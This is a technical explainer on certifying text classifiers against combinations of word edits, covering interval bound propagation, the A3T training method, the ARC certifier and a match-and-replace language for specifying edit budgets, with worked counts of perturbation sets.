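# Certifying text classifiers against programmable combinations of word edits

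## What a robustness certificate for a text classifier proves

A text classifier assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of writing, such as positive or negative to a film review, or one of four topics to a news story. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled examples. They are often accurate, but a change of wording that a human reader would barely notice can change the label they assign. Researchers call an input altered for this purpose an adversarial example. A common defence is to search for such inputs and add them to the training data. Certified robustness instead aims to prove mathematically that no alteration from a stated set changes the label.

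Researchers first built such proofs for image classifiers, and in 2019 two groups extended them to text classifiers, covering the replacement of words by synonyms. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) addresses much richer sets of alterations, which a user writes as short match-and-replace rules ("delete a stop word", "duplicate a word") with a limit on how often each may apply. Its training method, A3T, makes classifiers harder to fool but does not provide proofs. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) introduces ARC, which provides them.

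### From a sentence to a label

A neural network computes with numbers, so its first step replaces each word by a word vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers in which words with similar uses tend to have similar entries. The network then has to combine as many vectors as the sentence has words. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) does this one word at a time. It keeps a state, a list of numbers that starts at zero, and computes each new state from the next word and the old state:

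h₀ = 0, hᵢ = LSTM(xᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the i-th word. After the last word, a final layer turns the last state into one score for each label, and the label with the highest score is the answer. Since every state feeds into the next, a change to the third word of a review can alter every state from the third onward. Convolutional networks (CNNs), the other common design in this literature, instead apply one small set of weights to each short window of neighbouring words.

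Small edits can change a text classifier's label. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained a CNN on film reviews. It correctly labelled a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but labelled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found". Different kinds of edits can also change the label in combination. Zhang and colleagues report a network that labelled "this is pretty dicey material" negative, but positive after they changed "is" to "becomes" and doubled both "pretty" and the full stop.

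### The robustness condition

Write F for the classifier, x for a sentence and y for its correct label. The perturbation space S(x) is the set of all sentences that the permitted edits can make from x, including x itself. The classifier is robust on x when

for every z in S(x), F(z) = y.

A certificate proves this statement for one sentence and one perturbation space. It doesn't cover sentences outside S(x), so each new review needs its own proof. It also doesn't show that S(x) is a sensible set. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) took its synonyms from a paraphrase database, and in one altered review a film that "fails loudly" becomes one that "fails aloud". This substitution is odd but harmless. A worse one would make the certificate misleading in practice, even though it would still be formally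 valid.

One way to check the condition is to search for a counterexample. The attack in *HotFlip* (2017) has full access to the network and uses gradients, the rates at which the loss changes with each input, to estimate which small edit would increase the loss most. If the attack finds a sentence that flips the label, the classifier is not robust on x. If it finds none, the classifier may still not be robust, because the attack tries only a few members of S(x). Attacks on image classifiers have the same limitation. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that a network still recognised after the best perturbation from 200 attack steps and ten restarts. Exhaustive search found a perturbation within the same size limit that made the network classify the image as a two.

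Let the loss L(z) be the score of the highest-scoring wrong label minus the score of the correct one, so that it is negative when the classifier is right and positive when it is wrong. The classifier labels every sentence in S(x) correctly exactly when the maximum of L(z) over S(x) is below 0. The loss on any sentence that an attack tries is a lower bound on that maximum. A lower bound above 0 disproves robustness, but a lower bound of −2 doesn't prove it, because the true maximum could still be +5. An upper bound below 0 does prove robustness, because if a calculation shows that the maximum cannot exceed −0.1, for example, every sentence in S(x) must get the right label, and nobody has to check them individually.

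An upper bound above 0, however, does not show whether the classifier is robust. Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that certification can fail because the classifier is fragile or because the method is too loose. Exact methods avoid this ambiguity, but the exact problem is NP-complete for common networks, so the known algorithms can take exponential time. Methods that scale are therefore somewhat loose.

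### Four accuracies and their order

Papers on the subject summarise all this over a test set, with four percentages.

- Normal accuracy is the share of unaltered test sentences that the classifier labels correctly.
- HotFlip accuracy is the share that stay correct under the HotFlip attack.
- Exhaustive accuracy is the share on which the classifier is correct for every member of S(x), established by trying them all.
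- Certified accuracy is the share for which a given method produces a certificate.

Exhaustive accuracy is the true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on it, because a sentence with a counterexample cannot have a valid proof. HotFlip accuracy is an upper bound, because the attack tries only some of the combinations of edits that enumeration tries.

The figures can be far apart, as they were for the character-level classifiers that Huang and colleagues trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews. The permitted edits were up to three typos, each replacing a character with a neighbour on the keyboard.

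| Training | Normal | HotFlip | Exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| With random altered sentences added | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| With HotFlip's altered sentences added | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| On an upper bound of the loss | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

In the third row, about two thirds of the sentences that survived the HotFlip attack had a counterexample that it missed, so the HotFlip figure alone would wrongly suggest that training against the attack had nearly solved the problem. When the same group used synonyms instead of typos, the gap almost closed (76.8 against 74.6), probably because there were far fewer variants to search. With three edits, a test sentence had at most 5,136 synonym variants but up to 1,436,026 typo variants.

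Whether exhaustive accuracy can be computed depends on the same numbers. It requires running the classifier once for each member of S(x), so it suits short sentences, few options per word and small limits on the number of edits. Huang and colleagues had to stop at three typos and at five synonym swaps. For combined edits, Zhang and colleagues report at most 68,002 variants of a 56-word sentence with up to four stop-word deletions and two synonym swaps, which is feasible to check, but over 20 billion variants of a 300-character string with up to four deleted characters and one typo, which is not. When exhaustive accuracy can't be computed, only the two outer figures remain, and they are informative only if they are close together.

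### Interval bound propagation

Most upper bounds in this literature come from interval bound propagation (IBP). It replaces every number in the network with an interval, a lower and an upper limit, and computes the intervals layer by layer. Gowal and colleagues made IBP a practical way to train large image classifiers.

Suppose a toy classifier represents each word as one number, and a review has two words with permitted synonyms. The first word and its synonyms have the values 1, 1.5 and 2; the second and its synonyms have −2, 0 and 1. That makes nine possible sentences, which interval bound propagation (IBP) covers with one interval per word, [1, 2] and [−2, 1].

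1. It adds the two values. The lower limits add up and so do the upper limits, which gives [−1, 3].
2. It multiplies the sum by −2. A negative weight makes the ends trade places: −2 × 3 = −6 becomes the lower limit and −2 × −1 = 2 the upper, which gives [−6, 2].
3. It applies a ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest alone. The function never decreases, so applying it to both ends is enough, which gives [0, 2].

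If the classifier errs only when this last number exceeds 3, it makes no error on any of the nine sentences, and the proof took about as much computation as running the network twice. With fifty synonyms per word, the only extra work would be finding the smallest and largest value among them. An LSTM also multiplies two varying numbers inside its gates, which control how much of the old state is kept. Jia and colleagues bound each product by multiplying the end points in all four combinations and keeping the smallest and largest results.

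In the toy example, the upper bound of 2 is exact because the words reach it at the values 1 and −2. The bound can become loose when the same quantity reaches a later layer by two routes. Suppose two units both copy a value in [1, 2] and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent and returns [−1, 1]. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a small network that is robust but that IBP cannot certify because of this kind of error. The wrong score minus the right one is at most −0.3, but IBP's upper bound on that difference is 0.6.

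### Training on the bound

IBP gives loose bounds on an ordinary network, so researchers train the network to have tighter ones. They minimise a weighted sum of the normal loss and the upper bound on the worst-case loss, usually starting with a tiny perturbation space and enlarging it during training. This makes the classifier more robust and the bound more accurate.

Mao and colleagues explain the second effect for networks without ReLUs, where the algebra is simpler. With two layers of weights W₁ and W₂ and inputs that can vary by ε, the true output varies by |W₂W₁|ε, where the bars denote entrywise absolute values. IBP gives |W₂||W₁|ε. In the subtraction example, the true factor is |1 − 1| = 0 and the IBP factor is 1 + 1 = 2. Weights that cancel each other therefore inflate the bound, and training on the bound discourages them. The two expressions are equal exactly when, for each input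 and output, the contributions through all the hidden units have the same sign. This restricts the network severely. If W₂W₁ is a d × d matrix and neither W₁ nor W₂ contains zeros, only 2d − 1 of its d² signs can be chosen freely. Mao and colleagues found that IBP training also brings ReLU networks close to this condition, which accounts for much of their loss in accuracy.

Jia and colleagues found that training a CNN on the bound raised its certified accuracy on film reviews from 0.1% to 74.2%, but lowered its normal accuracy from 89% to 81%. Tighter bounds do not explain all of the gain, because the ordinary CNN was fragile, with only 7.9% of reviews surviving a search-based attack. For a CNN trained on randomly altered reviews, 35.2% survived the attack but only 0.3% were certified. Jia and colleagues could not determine how much of that gap came from a loose bound and how much from a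 weak attack, since a median review had 10³¹ variants. For the CNN trained on the bound, 75.0% survived the attack, so its true robust accuracy lies between 74.2% and 75.0%.

LSTMs did worse, with 63.0% certified. Jia and colleagues suspect this is because the computation is long and the bounds can loosen with each word. IBP is still used despite this, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) defines it essentially as it was defined in 2018, as a method for computing sound bounds on the differences between label scores.

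### What the 2019 certificates covered

Both 2019 papers certify substitutions only. Jia and colleagues give each position in the sentence a list of permitted words and allow every word to change at once. They draw the smallest box, one interval per coordinate, around the vectors of each position's permitted words. The box also contains many points that are not word vectors, so the arrangement of the vectors matters. They therefore let the network learn a transformation of the word vectors before drawing the boxes. Without it, no CNN exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on their development set.

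Giving all synonyms the same vector would make the classifier robust by construction, but it would also merge words with opposite meanings, because synonym lists chain together. Jia and colleagues found that in a vocabulary of 50,000 words, this would put 19,122 into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Huang and colleagues, who worked with CNNs, limited the number of substitutions to δ. Boxes around every position don't enforce this limit, because they include sentences in which every word has changed. Huang and colleagues instead treated the original sentence and all its single-substitution variants as points, moved each variant δ times as far from the original, and took the convex hull of the original and the moved points. This region contains every sentence with up to δ substitutions, and its corner points are enough to compute bounds for the first layer.

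Both constructions require the sentence to keep its length and word i to stay at position i. Deletion breaks both conditions. Deleting "the" from "to the movie was" leaves "movie" at position 2, "was" at position 3 and nothing at position 4. A box for position 2 would have to contain both "the" and "movie", which are not synonyms and whose vectors may lie far apart, and every later position would have the same problem. With two deletions, each later box would need to hold up to three unrelated words. Insertion shifts the words the other way. The region that Huang and colleagues use can't cover these edits either, because the dimension of its space is the number of words times the length of a word vector, so sentences of different lengths are not points in the same space. An LSTM takes fewer steps on a shorter sentence, so one bound would have to cover final states reached after different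 numbers of steps. Jia and colleagues named insertions and deletions as edits they still hoped to handle.

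## The specification language and the size of the sets it defines

A certificate that covers several kinds of edit at once needs an exact description of the sentences it covers, and the everyday names of edits are rarely exact enough. Huang and colleagues used "typo" to mean replacing a character with its keyboard neighbour. The experiments in Zhang's doctoral thesis *Towards Robust Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Software* (2024), which covers both A3T and ARC, imitate spelling mistakes with four edits: swapping two adjacent characters, deleting a character, inserting a keyboard neighbour to its right, and replacing it with a keyboard neighbour. *perturber* (2026), a paper on a catalogue of 68 named text edits, gives this ambiguity as a reason for having a catalogue, since two studies that report a figure for "typos" may have tested different edits.

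Zhang and colleagues dealt with the problem by writing a small language in which a user defines the set as a list of rules. Yuhao Zhang's research summary, *Robustness of Deep Learning Model Inference*, explains that earlier work used alterations made for particular attacks, such as synonym substitution, which did not fit many other situations. The language lets a user specify the edits that matter for one application. For film reviews, these might be deleting stop words (very common words such as "the", "to" and "of") and doubling exclamation and question marks.

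### Match, replace and budget

Each rule, or transformation, is a pair T = (φ, f). The match function φ takes s consecutive words and returns 1 if a user may change them and 0 otherwise. The replace function f takes the same s words and returns a set of strings, each t words long, that may replace them. The numbers s and t are fixed for each transformation. The same definitions also work for characters.

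Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two transformations. The first deletes "to" and "the":

φdel(w) = 1 if w is "to" or "the", and 0 otherwise; fdel(w) = {ε}

where ε is the empty string, so s = 1 and t = 0. The second replaces "movie":

φsub(w) = 1 if w is "movie", and 0 otherwise; fsub(w) = {"film", "movies"}

A specification lists the transformations and their budgets, S = {(T1, δ1), ..., (Tn, δn)}, where δi is the maximum number of times Ti may be applied to a sentence. For example, S = {(Tdel, 1), (Tsub, 1)} allows at most one deletion and one substitution. In the sentence "to the movie", Tdel can delete "to", "the" or neither, and Tsub can leave "movie" unchanged or replace it with either of two other words. This gives 3 × 3 = 9 sentences, including the original.

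| | "movie" stays | "film" | "movies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | to the movie | to the film | to the movies |
| "to" deleted | the movie | the film | the movies |
| "the" deleted | to movie | to film | to movies |

The one-word sentence "movie" is not in the set, because it takes two deletions. Raising the deletion budget to 2 would add a fourth row with "movie", "film" and "movies", bringing the total to 12 sentences.

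### Which sentences belong to the set

Zhang formally defines S(x) using matches. A match is a stretch of the original sentence x, from position l to position r, together with the transformation that applies to it. A sentence y belongs to S(x) if some list of matches in x meets four conditions.

1. Every match is valid, meaning that the match function of its transformation returns 1 on that stretch.
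2. No two matches share a word.
3. No transformation appears in more matches than its budget.
4. Replacing each matched stretch with one of the strings that its replace function returns, and leaving all other words alone, gives y.

For "the film", the list has two matches, Tdel at position 1 and Tsub at position 3. Both are valid, they share no word, and each transformation appears once. The list may also be empty, so x itself always belongs to S(x).

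All replacements happen in parallel. Every match function takes the original sentence as input, never another rule's output, so the order of the edits makes no difference. This keeps the sets much smaller than repeated rewriting would. Wolfram Science's *String transformations* gives four rules for strings of A and B: A becomes AA, AA becomes A, A becomes B, and B becomes A. Applied repeatedly, these rules can turn any such string into any other. Under the four conditions above, even with unlimited budgets, they turn AB into only five other strings (AA, BA, BB, AAA and AAB), since the first letter has three options, the second has two, and no letter can change twice.

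It also limits how long the altered sentences can be. A transformation that turns s words into t words adds t − s words each time it applies, so Zhang and colleagues bound the length of any member of S(x) by the length of x plus the sum of (t − s) × δ over all transformations that lengthen the sentence. A 20-word sentence with two permitted duplications can grow to at most 22 words.

Each transformation has its own budget, and the notation has no entry for a total. The specification {(Tdel, 2), (Tsub, 2)} therefore permits up to four edits. To allow at most two edits in total, a user can certify the sentence against each of three specifications, {(Tdel, 2)}, {(Tdel, 1), (Tsub, 1)} and {(Tsub, 2)}, because their sets together contain exactly the sentences that two or fewer edits can produce. Two kinds of edit with the same s and t can also share a budget if the user merges them into one transformation.

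Zhang reports that an earlier version of ARC's code allowed three duplications in some cases when the budget was two. A proof for a larger set also holds for any smaller set inside it, so the certificates were still valid, but the bounds were looser than necessary. The thesis gives updated results for the affected LSTM.

According to Zhang and colleagues' documentation, users of the library that accompanies A3T write a transformation as two Python functions. `get_pos` takes the words of a sentence and returns the start and end of every stretch that may change. `transformer` takes the sentence and one of those stretches and returns the possible replacements one at a time. A specification is a list such as `[(Sub(True), 2), (Ins(), 2), (Del(), 2)]`, which allows up to two substitutions, two insertions and two deletions. The order of this list affects the HotFlip attack, although mathematically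 a specification is an unordered set. The code is also more permissive than the definition, because `get_pos` can use the whole sentence to pick a stretch, whereas φ can use only the s words that it may change.

### Common edits written as rules

Five edits cover most of what the literature on word-level robustness considers.

| Edit | s → t | The match function accepts | The replace function returns | Example |
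|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | 1 → 1 | a word with listed synonyms | each of its synonyms | movie → film |
| Stop-word deletion | 1 → 0 | a word on the stop list | the empty string | the → (nothing) |
| Duplication | 1 → 2 | any word | the word twice | pretty → pretty pretty |
| Insertion | 1 → 2 | a word that may have a new neighbour | the word followed by each permitted new word | good → good old |
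| Exchange of neighbours | 2 → 2 | any two adjacent words | the same two in reverse order | really good → good really |

An inserted word doesn't exist in the original, so the insertion rule matches the word to its left and returns that word followed by the new one. Inserting a word at the start of the sentence needs a second rule that returns the new word first. Duplication is insertion where the new word must be a copy of the matched one. A 20-word sentence therefore has 20 possible single duplications, compared with a million single insertions if the new word could be any of 50,000 in a vocabulary.

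Two perturbation spaces from 2019 fit into the same notation. Huang and colleagues certified classifiers against up to three synonym substitutions, or {(TSubSyn, 3)}. Jia and colleagues let every word change to a synonym at once, which Zhang and colleagues write as {(TSubSyn, ∞)}.

Some sentiment datasets come as parse trees, in which each sentence branches into phrases and the words are the leaves. Zhang and colleagues also define the edits on these trees, for a version of the LSTM that reads them. Deleting a stop word removes its leaf, and the neighbouring branch takes the parent's place. Duplicating a word replaces its leaf with a branch that has two leaves, each holding that word. Substituting a word changes the word in its leaf but not the shape of the tree.

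### A specification for film reviews

The most elaborate specification in these papers is Sreview, which Zhang and colleagues designed after inspecting the most frequent word sequences in a training set of film reviews. It has four rules of its own, each with a budget of 1, and also allows up to two synonym substitutions.

| Transformation | Budget | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Treview1 | 1 | exchange one of "this is", "this 's", "it is", "it 's" for another |
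| Treview2 | 1 | exchange one of "the movie", "the film", "this movie", "this film", "a movie", "a film" for another, or one of "the movies", "the films", "these movies", "these films" for another |
| Treview3 | 1 | delete "one of" from "one of the most ..." or "one of the ...est" |
| Treview4 | 1 | double a question mark or an exclamation mark |
| TSubSyn | 2 | replace a word with a synonym |

(The dataset treats "'s" as a separate word.) Treview2 has one group of phrases for the singular and one for the plural. The two groups share a budget because they form a single transformation, so if a review mentions both "this movie" and "these films", only one of the two phrases can change.

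In this language, a rule that depends on context must include that context in its match. Treview3, for example, should delete "one of" only when a superlative follows, but a match function can check only the words it matches. The rule must therefore match four words, such as "one of the funniest", and return two, "the funniest". Because all four words belong to the match, no other transformation may apply to "funniest" in the same altered sentence, even though Treview3 leaves that word unchanged.

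For the review "this is one of the funniest films !", Treview1 gives four versions of the opening, Treview3 optionally deletes "one of", and Treview4 optionally doubles the exclamation mark. Treview2 doesn't apply, because "the" and "films" are not adjacent. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 sentences before any synonym substitutions. One of them is "it 's the funniest films ! !", which is ungrammatical because deleting "one of" leaves "films" plural.

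### Edits that the rules exclude

The ban on overlapping matches excludes some sentences that a reader would expect in the set. In "this is pretty dicey material", Treview1 can turn "this is" into "it is", and TSubSyn can turn "is" into "becomes". But "it becomes pretty dicey material" is not in Sreview(x), because both edits would have to match the same "is".

The same condition prevents a synonym from replacing the copy of a duplicated word. Duplication can turn "good" into "good good", but a synonym rule cannot then turn that into "good great". The second "good" is not in the original sentence, so no match function can find it, and the first is already part of the duplication. A longer rule can produce this edit by matching one word and returning every pair made from the word and its synonyms. With five synonyms, its replace function lists 6 × 6 = 36 pairs, while plain duplication lists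 one.

The longer list is a small cost. Keeping the budgets correct is more awkward, because a synonym that arrives through the new rule does not count towards the budget of TSubSyn. Suppose the limits are two duplications and two substitutions, and each replaced copy counts as one substitution. Let Tone double a word and replace exactly one of the copies, and let Tboth double it and replace both. The user then needs four specifications, with a certificate for each:

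- {(Tdup, 2), (Tsub, 2)}
- {(Tdup, 1), (Tsub, 1), (Tone, 1)}
- {(Tone, 2)}
- {(Tdup, 1), (Tboth, 1)}

Two edits to one word raise a similar issue. If "film" is a synonym of "movie" and "picture" is a synonym of "film", a specification with two substitutions does not turn "movie" into "picture". A user can add the synonyms of synonyms to the list for "movie", but this lengthens the list from k entries to as many as k + k². Meaning also drifts along such chains. When Jia and colleagues followed them to the end, "excellent" and "terrible" ended up in one group. Similarly, a budget of two duplications permits two different words to appear twice, but not one word to appear three times. A rule that rewrites one word as three would allow this.

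Deleting a word can also make two separated words adjacent, but a rule that swaps neighbours cannot then exchange them, because they were not neighbours in the original. For example, deleting "and" from "funny and sad" gives "funny sad", but producing "sad funny" requires a rule that matches three words and returns two.

Exchanging neighbours moves a word by at most one place, since each word can take part in only one exchange. Each longer distance needs its own rule, because s is fixed. For example, getting from "yesterday I saw the film" to "I saw the film yesterday" takes a rule that matches all five words and returns them with the first at the end. In a 20-word sentence, moving one word to any other place can produce 19² = 361 new orders, and covering them takes 19 rules, for stretches of 2 to 20 words. If all 19 went into one specification with a budget of 1 each, several words could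 move at once, so a user who wants a single move would again need a separate specification for each rule. Each move also prevents other edits to the words that the moved word passes. Moving the first word of the sentence to the end therefore rules out all synonym substitutions, unless the replace function lists the moved sentence together with all its synonym variants.

Free paraphrase is even harder to specify. A fixed-length rule can capture a regular pattern, such as turning "critics loved it" into "it was loved by critics". The match function would check for a noun, a verb and a pronoun, and the replace function would return the five-word passive version. "Most of the critics loved it" would need another rule because it is longer. For a paraphrase that follows no pattern, say from "the plot made no sense" to "nothing in the story added up", a user has to write out both sentences. Any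 finite set of altered sentences can be defined this way, with rules as long as the sentence itself, but such a specification is a list of sentences and leaves out every paraphrase its author did not think of.

*DReX*, an earlier paper by Alur, D'Antoni and Raghothaman, presents a more expressive language. It covers all regular string transformations, a well-studied class that includes exchanging whole substrings and reversing a string. The match-and-replace language gives up this expressiveness, which seems to be a deliberate trade. Zhang explains that the ban on overlaps complicates the definition but guarantees that each part of the input is in only one transformation. Both methods use this property, which lets ARC work through a sentence from left to right without listing the variants.

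### Form and meaning

A transformation describes the form of an edit, so the user writing the rule must judge whether the altered sentence keeps its meaning and deserves the same label. The examples that Zhang and colleagues print vary in quality. In one review from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, two substitutions change "an astonishing lack of passion" to "an astounding absence of passion", which reads well. Another altered review contains "pretty pretty dicey material . .", which no reviewer would write, though a reader would still take it as negative. The ordinary network labelled both altered reviews positive, so both are fair evidence of fragility.

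Some permitted edits change the meaning. "A" is on the list of stop words, and deleting it from "the film has a few good jokes" leaves "the film has few good jokes", which is a criticism. Treview2 can turn "I loved this movie" into "I loved a film", which may no longer be about the film under review. The robustness condition requires the original label on every member of S(x), so a classifier that correctly labels "few good jokes" as negative fails on that review, which lowers its exhaustive accuracy.

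A user can avoid this by tightening the match function, with the drawback described for Treview3. To protect "a few", the deletion rule would have to match both "a" and the next word, check that the next word isn't "few", and return only that word. The next word then couldn't be replaced with a synonym whenever "a" is deleted. It may be simpler to take "a" off the stop list, which makes the certificate cover fewer edits but doesn't restrict the other rules.

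### Counting the sentences

The size of S(x) depends on the length of the sentence, the number of options per word and the budgets. Let the sentence have N words, and let C(N, i) be the number of ways to choose i of them.

If each word in an N-word text has k synonyms, there are C(N, i) ways to choose i words to replace and kⁱ ways to choose their synonyms. The number of ways to make up to δ substitutions is therefore the sum of C(N, i)kⁱ for i from 0 to δ. Duplication offers one option per word, so its count is the sum of C(N, i) over the same range. Stop-word deletion has the same formula as duplication, with the number of stop words in place of N.

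Counting exchanges of neighbouring words takes one more step, because the exchanged pairs must not overlap. With exactly i exchanges, a sentence of N words consists of i pairs and N − 2i single words, or N − i items in total. Choosing which i items are the pairs determines the exchanges, so there are C(N − i, i) ways to make them. Free reordering has no such restriction, and N different words can be arranged in N! orders, where N! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N.

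For a sentence of 20 words and 5 synonyms for each, the numbers are as follows.

| Edit | Ways with up to δ edits | δ = 2 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution, k = 5 | sum of C(N, i)kⁱ | 4,851 | 6²⁰ ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Duplication | sum of C(N, i) | 211 | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 |
| Exchange of neighbours | sum of C(N − i, i) | 173 | 10,946 |
| Free reordering | – | – | 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

The last two rows show that swapping neighbouring words is a weak form of reordering. Even with an unlimited budget, it reaches fewer than 11,000 of the 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders.

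For a combination of edits, the total is nearly the product of the counts for each edit alone. With exactly i substitutions and j duplications, there are C(20, i) × 5ⁱ ways to substitute and C(20 − i, j) ways to duplicate, because the duplications must fall on the remaining 20 − i words. The specification {(TSubSyn, 2), (Tdup, 2)} gives nine cases, since i and j each range from 0 to 2.

| | 0 duplications | 1 duplication | 2 duplications |
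|---|---|---|---|
| 0 substitutions | 1 | 20 | 190 |
| 1 substitution | 100 | 1,900 | 17,100 |
| 2 substitutions | 4,750 | 85,500 | 726,750 |

The total is 836,311 ways to edit the sentence. Each cell holds the sentences that use each transformation an exact number of times, which Zhang and colleagues call a tight perturbation space. A specification always splits into (δ1 + 1) × ... × (δn + 1) such spaces, here 3 × 3 = 9. About 87% of the ways are in the cell where both budgets are fully used. If a word could be replaced with a synonym and that synonym then duplicated, the total would be 4,851 × 211 = 1,023,561, so the ban on overlaps removes about 18%.

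These figures count ways to edit, and two ways can produce the same sentence. For example, doubling either word in "very very" gives "very very very". The number of distinct sentences is therefore at most 836,311, and somewhat lower when the original sentence has the same word twice in a row.

Zhang and colleagues describe perturbation spaces as exponentially large in the length of the input, which is true when the budgets are unlimited or grow with the sentence. With fixed budgets, the growth is polynomial, with an exponent equal to the sum of the budgets. That sum is 4 in the example, so doubling the sentence length should multiply the count by about 2⁴ = 16. Doubling it to 40 words gives 14,626,021 ways, about 17 times as many. Even growth of degree 4 makes enumeration infeasible for long reviews, and each extra unit of budget raises the exponent by one.

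Actual sets can be far smaller than such formulas suggest, because match functions reject most words. Only some words are stop words, and many have no listed synonym. For example, the 56-word sentence has 68,002 variants with budgets of four deletions and two substitutions. If every word could be deleted and had five synonyms, the same budgets would allow about 13.3 billion ways to edit the sentence, nearly 200,000 times as many.

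Character-level rules that can delete any character have no such filter. In the 300-character string with over 20 billion variants, there are C(300, 4), or about 331 million, ways to choose the four deletions. With nearly 300 characters left to change, the one typo has to multiply that number by only about 60 to reach 20 billion. A classifier that processed 10,000 strings a second would check the 68,002 sentences in seven seconds, but would need more than three weeks for the 20 billion variants of that string.

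## A3T: training that searches some edits and bounds the others

*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations* (2020) introduced A3T together with the specification language. A3T trains convolutional classifiers to give the correct label on every sentence in a perturbation space. It doesn't produce certificates, so checking whether the trained classifier is robust on a given sentence still requires trying every variant. It also doesn't apply to recurrent networks such as LSTMs.

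These limits come from how A3T treats different edits. For some edits, it computes an upper bound on the damage they can do. The bound requires edits that preserve the length of the sentence and an affine first layer, meaning one that computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants. A convolutional layer qualifies, but an LSTM does not, because it multiplies varying numbers inside its gates. For edits that change the length, A3T searches for the worst sentences and keeps only the few worst it finds, which proves nothing about the rest. A year later, Zhang and colleagues filled both gaps with ARC, which certifies LSTMs and handles edits that change the length.

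### Splitting the specification

Search works for any edit but can miss the worst-case sentences. An interval bound covers every edited sentence but can reduce accuracy, and nobody had a suitable one for deletions or insertions.

A3T therefore splits the specification S into two smaller ones: Saug, whose edits it searches, and Sabs, whose edits it bounds. Zhang and colleagues chose the split by hand and regard it as a hyperparameter for the user to tune. Their code labels only substitutions and swaps of neighbours as length-preserving, so only these built-in edits can go into Sabs. In the main experiments they bounded substitutions alone and searched everything else, including swaps.

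For a training sentence x with label y, one step of A3T works as follows.

1. It looks for the k sentences in Saug(x) on which the network has the highest loss. One version, A3T(HotFlip), uses the gradient-guided attack. The other, A3T(search), tries every sentence in Saug(x).
2. Around each of these k sentences, z, it builds a region that contains all of Sabs(z).
3. It pushes each region through the network as intervals, which gives an upper bound on the loss over that region.
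4. It takes the largest of the k bounds and adds it to the normal loss on x, with weights λ and 1 − λ.
5. It adjusts the network to reduce this sum.

The experiments used k = 2. The weight λ rises during training, so the network first learns the task and then learns to resist the edits. Huang and colleagues had used a similar schedule for substitutions alone, lowering the weight on the normal loss steadily from 1 to 0.25.

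In the previous section's table of nine variants of "to the movie", each row fixed the deletion and each column the substitution. If A3T searches deletions and bounds substitutions, it compares the losses of "to the movie", "the movie" and "to movie", picks the two with the highest losses, and bounds the loss over each of their rows. The remaining row contributes nothing to the training loss unless it is the row without a deletion, which still contributes the normal loss on "to the movie".

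The saving is much larger for longer sentences. The 20-word sentence from the previous section, with five synonyms per word, has 836,311 variants under two duplications and two substitutions. A3T(search) tries only the 211 ways to duplicate up to two words. It then builds two regions, each from at most 111 points, since a 22-word sentence has 110 single substitutions plus the sentence itself.

### What the training loss measures

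The loss that A3T minimises can be above or below the true worst loss, whereas an attack gives a lower bound and interval bound propagation gives an upper bound. Suppose the losses for "to the movie" are as follows, where a positive number means a wrong label.

| Searched sentence | Its own loss | Worst loss in its row | Interval bound for the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| to the movie | −2.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
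| the movie | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| to movie | −1.5 | −1.2 | −0.4 |

With k = 2, A3T selects "the movie" and "to movie" because their own losses are highest, and gives −0.1. The true worst loss is 0.5, on a variant of "to the movie", so A3T underestimates it. If the worst loss in the top row were −1.8, the true maximum would be −0.6 and A3T's −0.1 would overestimate it. Trying every sentence in Saug(x) doesn't fix the problem, since the sentence with the highest loss before substitution may not have the highest loss after it.

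If k were large enough to include every sentence in Saug(x), the result would be a true upper bound. The edits that produce a sentence in S(x) share no words, so making the searched edits first and the bounded ones afterwards gives the same sentence. The regions would also contain a few sentences outside S(x), which would only make the bound looser. For example, after "good" has become "good good", a substitution around the new sentence can turn it into "good great", which is not in S(x) because matches may not overlap.

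Jia and colleagues' training loss was an upper bound, so they could get a certificate from it. A3T's loss does not give this guarantee when k is 2. A user could in principle certify a trained A3T network by bounding the region around every member of Saug(x), but Zhang and colleagues did not report doing this. They measured robustness with HotFlip and by enumeration.

### The stretched convex hull

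The region around a sentence generalises the one Huang and colleagues built for substitutions. Concatenating the sentence's word vectors gives a point x in a high-dimensional space. Let Δ = δ1 + ... + δn be the sum of the budgets.

1. Apply each rule once in every possible way, separately from the others, which gives the points x₁, ..., xₘ.
2. Compute the displacement xᵢ − x for each of them.
3. Stretch each displacement by Δ, which gives vᵢ = x + Δ(xᵢ − x).
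4. Take the convex hull of x and all the vᵢ, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

Zhang and colleagues thus avoid enumerating combinations of edits.

The example in the A3T paper is the string "cc", with one rule that replaces a letter with its predecessor in the alphabet and another that replaces it with its successor, each with a budget of 1. If b, c and d are the numbers 2, 3 and 4, then "cc" is the point (3, 3), and the single edits give (2, 3), (3, 2), (4, 3) and (3, 4), the corners of a diamond. Doubling the diamond's size moves the corners to (1, 3), (3, 1), (5, 3) and (3, 5). It then also contains "bd" at (2, 4) and "db" at (4, 2), which take both rules to produce.

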